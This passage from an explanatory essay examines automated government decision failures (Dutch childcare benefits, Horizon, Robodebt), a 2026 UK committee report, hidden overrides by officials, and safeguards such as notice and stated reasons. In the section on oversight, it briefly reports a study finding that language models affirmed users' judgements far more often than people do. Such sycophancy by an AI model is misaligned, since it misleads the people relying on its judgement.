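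*Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found that the tax authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also criticised parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. That month prosecutors decided not to bring criminal charges against the tax authority, and later that year the data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for how it had used nationality data. The government offered victims at least €30,000 each. By 2025 about 69,000 parents had applied, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

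### Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office, a company owned by the UK government, introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded what each branch sold and how much cash it should hold. The subpostmasters who ran the branches were self-employed, and their contracts made them pay for losses they had caused through carelessness or error. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually assumed that the subpostmaster had caused it.

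Some shortfalls that Horizon reported didn't exist. In 2015, staff at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, scanned a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, and when staff pressed a key repeatedly, Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu later found the same fault at dozens of other branches.

Fujitsu's engineers could correct the records and even change branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied the remote access for years. Subpostmasters could only phone a helpline, and many remember being told that nobody else had the problem.

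The way courts treated computer evidence made the problem worse. Until 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament then abolished that rule, and courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. That evidence was held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself. Civil defendants could be at just as great a disadvantage. In 2007 a judge held that Lee Castleton had to disprove the accounts he had signed, and ordered him to pay about £26,000. He also faced £321,000 in legal costs and went bankrupt.

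Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. In 2019 a group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates persuaded the High Court that the original system had not been remotely robust. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024, and the government accepted that this might clear some people who were guilty.

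By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,300 claimants. The inquiry's first report, in July 2025, covered the harm and the compensation, and left who was responsible to a later report. Police were investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice, but did not expect trials before 2027.

### Three wrong questions

| | What officials asked | What they needed to know | Would a more accurate machine have helped? |
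| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Does averaged income exceed reported income? | What did this person earn in each fortnight? | No, because the calculation was correct and the method was unlawful |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Is any payment or document missing? | How much benefit was this parent due? | Somewhat, but the penalty would still have been ruinous |
| Horizon | Can the subpostmaster explain the shortfall? | Is there a shortfall? | Yes, because the shortfalls came from faults in the software |

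None of these systems needed advanced AI. Robodebt averaged annual income over 26 fortnights, Horizon did bookkeeping, and the Dutch model scored ordinary administrative records. Accuracy testing would have exposed Horizon's faults, but Robodebt's software could have passed because it did what its designers intended. An agency therefore needs a lawyer to check that the calculation is a lawful basis for the decision, as well as an engineer to check that the software performs it correctly.

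In all three cases, the person with the least information had to prove the machine or the authority wrong. Reversal came mainly through general measures, such as zeroing all averaged debts or quashing convictions by statute. This was sensible, because correcting the same error hundreds of thousands of times through individual appeals is very slow. General measures are less precise and may compensate or clear a few people who don't deserve it, but after years of wrongful enforcement, that is probably the smaller injustice.

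### The 2026 committee report

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people are often unaware of AI's role in decisions about them, and that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. The committee made 20 recommendations, and the government had two months to respond (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, 2026).

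The committee concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for clearer and stronger data protection rules on automated decisions, a legal duty to state when and how an organisation uses AI that significantly affects people, and a single regulator with the power to impose sanctions.

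These proposals would help a claimant who suspects software was behind a decision. They might have done less about Robodebt, because a new law could easily define AI in a way that excludes a scheme that divides by 26. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has a project that may cover such systems. Local Government Lawyer reports that the project's definition of automated decision-making includes "algorithmic processes" as well as AI.

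### Officials who work around the system

Some front-line staff resist a system without formally overriding it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in American pretrial services and visited eight local areas. In Virginia, pretrial officers calculate risk scores for people awaiting trial and give the judge a recommendation. An officer who disagrees with the recommendation can override it but must justify this to the court in writing.

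Officers can also change the score earlier, by deciding what to enter. Virginia's tool includes a question on whether the defendant is employed, defined as working at least 20 hours a week. One officer counted work on which the defendant might not be paying tax, because he thought the question was really about whether the person's time had some structure. That reading may well be sensible, but another officer could score the same defendant differently, and neither score would be recorded as an override.

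Jail staff can also affect the result. The Virginia tool requires an interview, and pretrial officers suspected that some jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined one, to avoid arranging it. The judge then saw no score and might assume the defendant had refused to cooperate.

Riley's interviews show how staff override software without recording it, but not how often. They also show that audits miss these cases if they count only formal overrides. If a benefits officer records a doubtful deposit as a loan so that the software won't flag it, the agency's records will suggest that the officer agreed with the software's result. The agency also won't learn that the software misreads loans. Making formal overrides quicker and safer for staff would probably reduce the number of hidden ones.

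Officials may also ration their overrides. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who can override the standard rule only a limited number of times, perhaps because housing is scarce or a manager is watching. For each case, the caseworker compares the benefit of overriding now with the expected value of saving the override for later.

Suppose a caseworker has one override left for two cases, and an override has an even chance of helping in each. If a helpful override always brings a benefit of 10, saving it for the second case is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the caseworker uses it in the first case if it would help there. Now suppose a helpful override brings a benefit of 1 nine times out of ten and 91 the other time. The average benefit is still 10 and saving the override is still worth 5, but the caseworker now passes over the small benefits. The chance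 of an override in the first case falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. Multiplying all the benefits by the same amount would change neither percentage. A caseworker may therefore have a low override rate because they are waiting for an emergency or because they aren't paying attention.

Pokharel and colleagues studied records from homelessness services in St. Louis and found that caseworkers' overrides more often assigned people to a type of housing when places in it had just become free. Override rates were also highest on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing. The researchers also had to infer the standard rule from past decisions. If the pattern is real, a family's chance of an exception depends partly on the day it asks. The agency could reduce this effect by holding back some places for later exceptions.

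### Oversight as a relationship among people

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers and with the people it affects. A confident score can discourage an official from asking a colleague, even though officials learn to recognise bad scores partly through such conversations. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did. That study is about chatbots, so it is weak evidence about risk scores. Banks proposes a theory but does not test it.

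But Horizon fits the theory well. Each subpostmaster saw only their own unexplained shortfall and could easily believe they had made a mistake. Fujitsu's engineers knew about faults but had little contact with the subpostmasters affected. The pattern became much harder to deny once subpostmasters compared their experiences. An agency could make such comparisons easier by letting officers, developers and claimants' advisers review disputed cases together, though the meetings would achieve little unless someone there could order a correction.

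### Testing four safeguards

*Notice* means telling people that a system was involved and what result it produced. Subpostmasters already knew that Horizon had produced the figures, but they also needed to know that other branches were reporting unexplained shortfalls. An authority should therefore disclose known faults and error rates too. Letters alone aren't enough, because some people have moved or are too ill to deal with them, so a failure to reply is poor evidence that someone owes a debt.

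*Reasons* would probably have been the most effective safeguard against Robodebt. If a letter had said "we divided your yearly income by 26", the student could have spotted the mistake in a minute, and a lawyer the illegality. Reasons would have helped less in the Dutch case, where a parent could have received an accurate one and still owed €10,000. Officials should also record their reasons when they decide. Sales notes that courts are wary of new reasons that appear only after a challenge, and thinks they should be just as wary when an official can't explain why the system reached its result.

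*Suspending enforcement during an appeal* stops the state from enforcing a mistaken decision before anyone has examined it. For an alleged past debt, this costs the authority little, since it has already paid the money out. The choice is harder for current payments. Suppose 100 people appeal after the benefits agency stops their payments of £400 a month, 20 of them are honest, and appeals take three months. Continuing to pay everyone gives the honest claimants £24,000 they are owed and the others £96,000 they are not. An agency that thinks withholding a pound from an honest claimant is four times as bad as paying one to a fraudster would be indifferent between continuing and stopping the payments, and would prefer to continue them if it could later recover some of the £96,000. Guaranteed payment might also attract hopeless appeals. Deciding appeals in one month would cut both sums by two-thirds.

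A *named accountable official* gives people someone to question. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, guidance for London's boroughs, says there must always be a human who can control an automated process, explain what happened and respond to residents. If that human is the benefits officer, the agency has only created another moral crumple zone. The named official should be senior enough to suspend the whole system, and tribunals should send that person every decision against the system. If one Australian official had been required either to stop income averaging after the first few tribunal defeats or to defend it in a higher court, the government would probably have had to address its legality well before November 2019.
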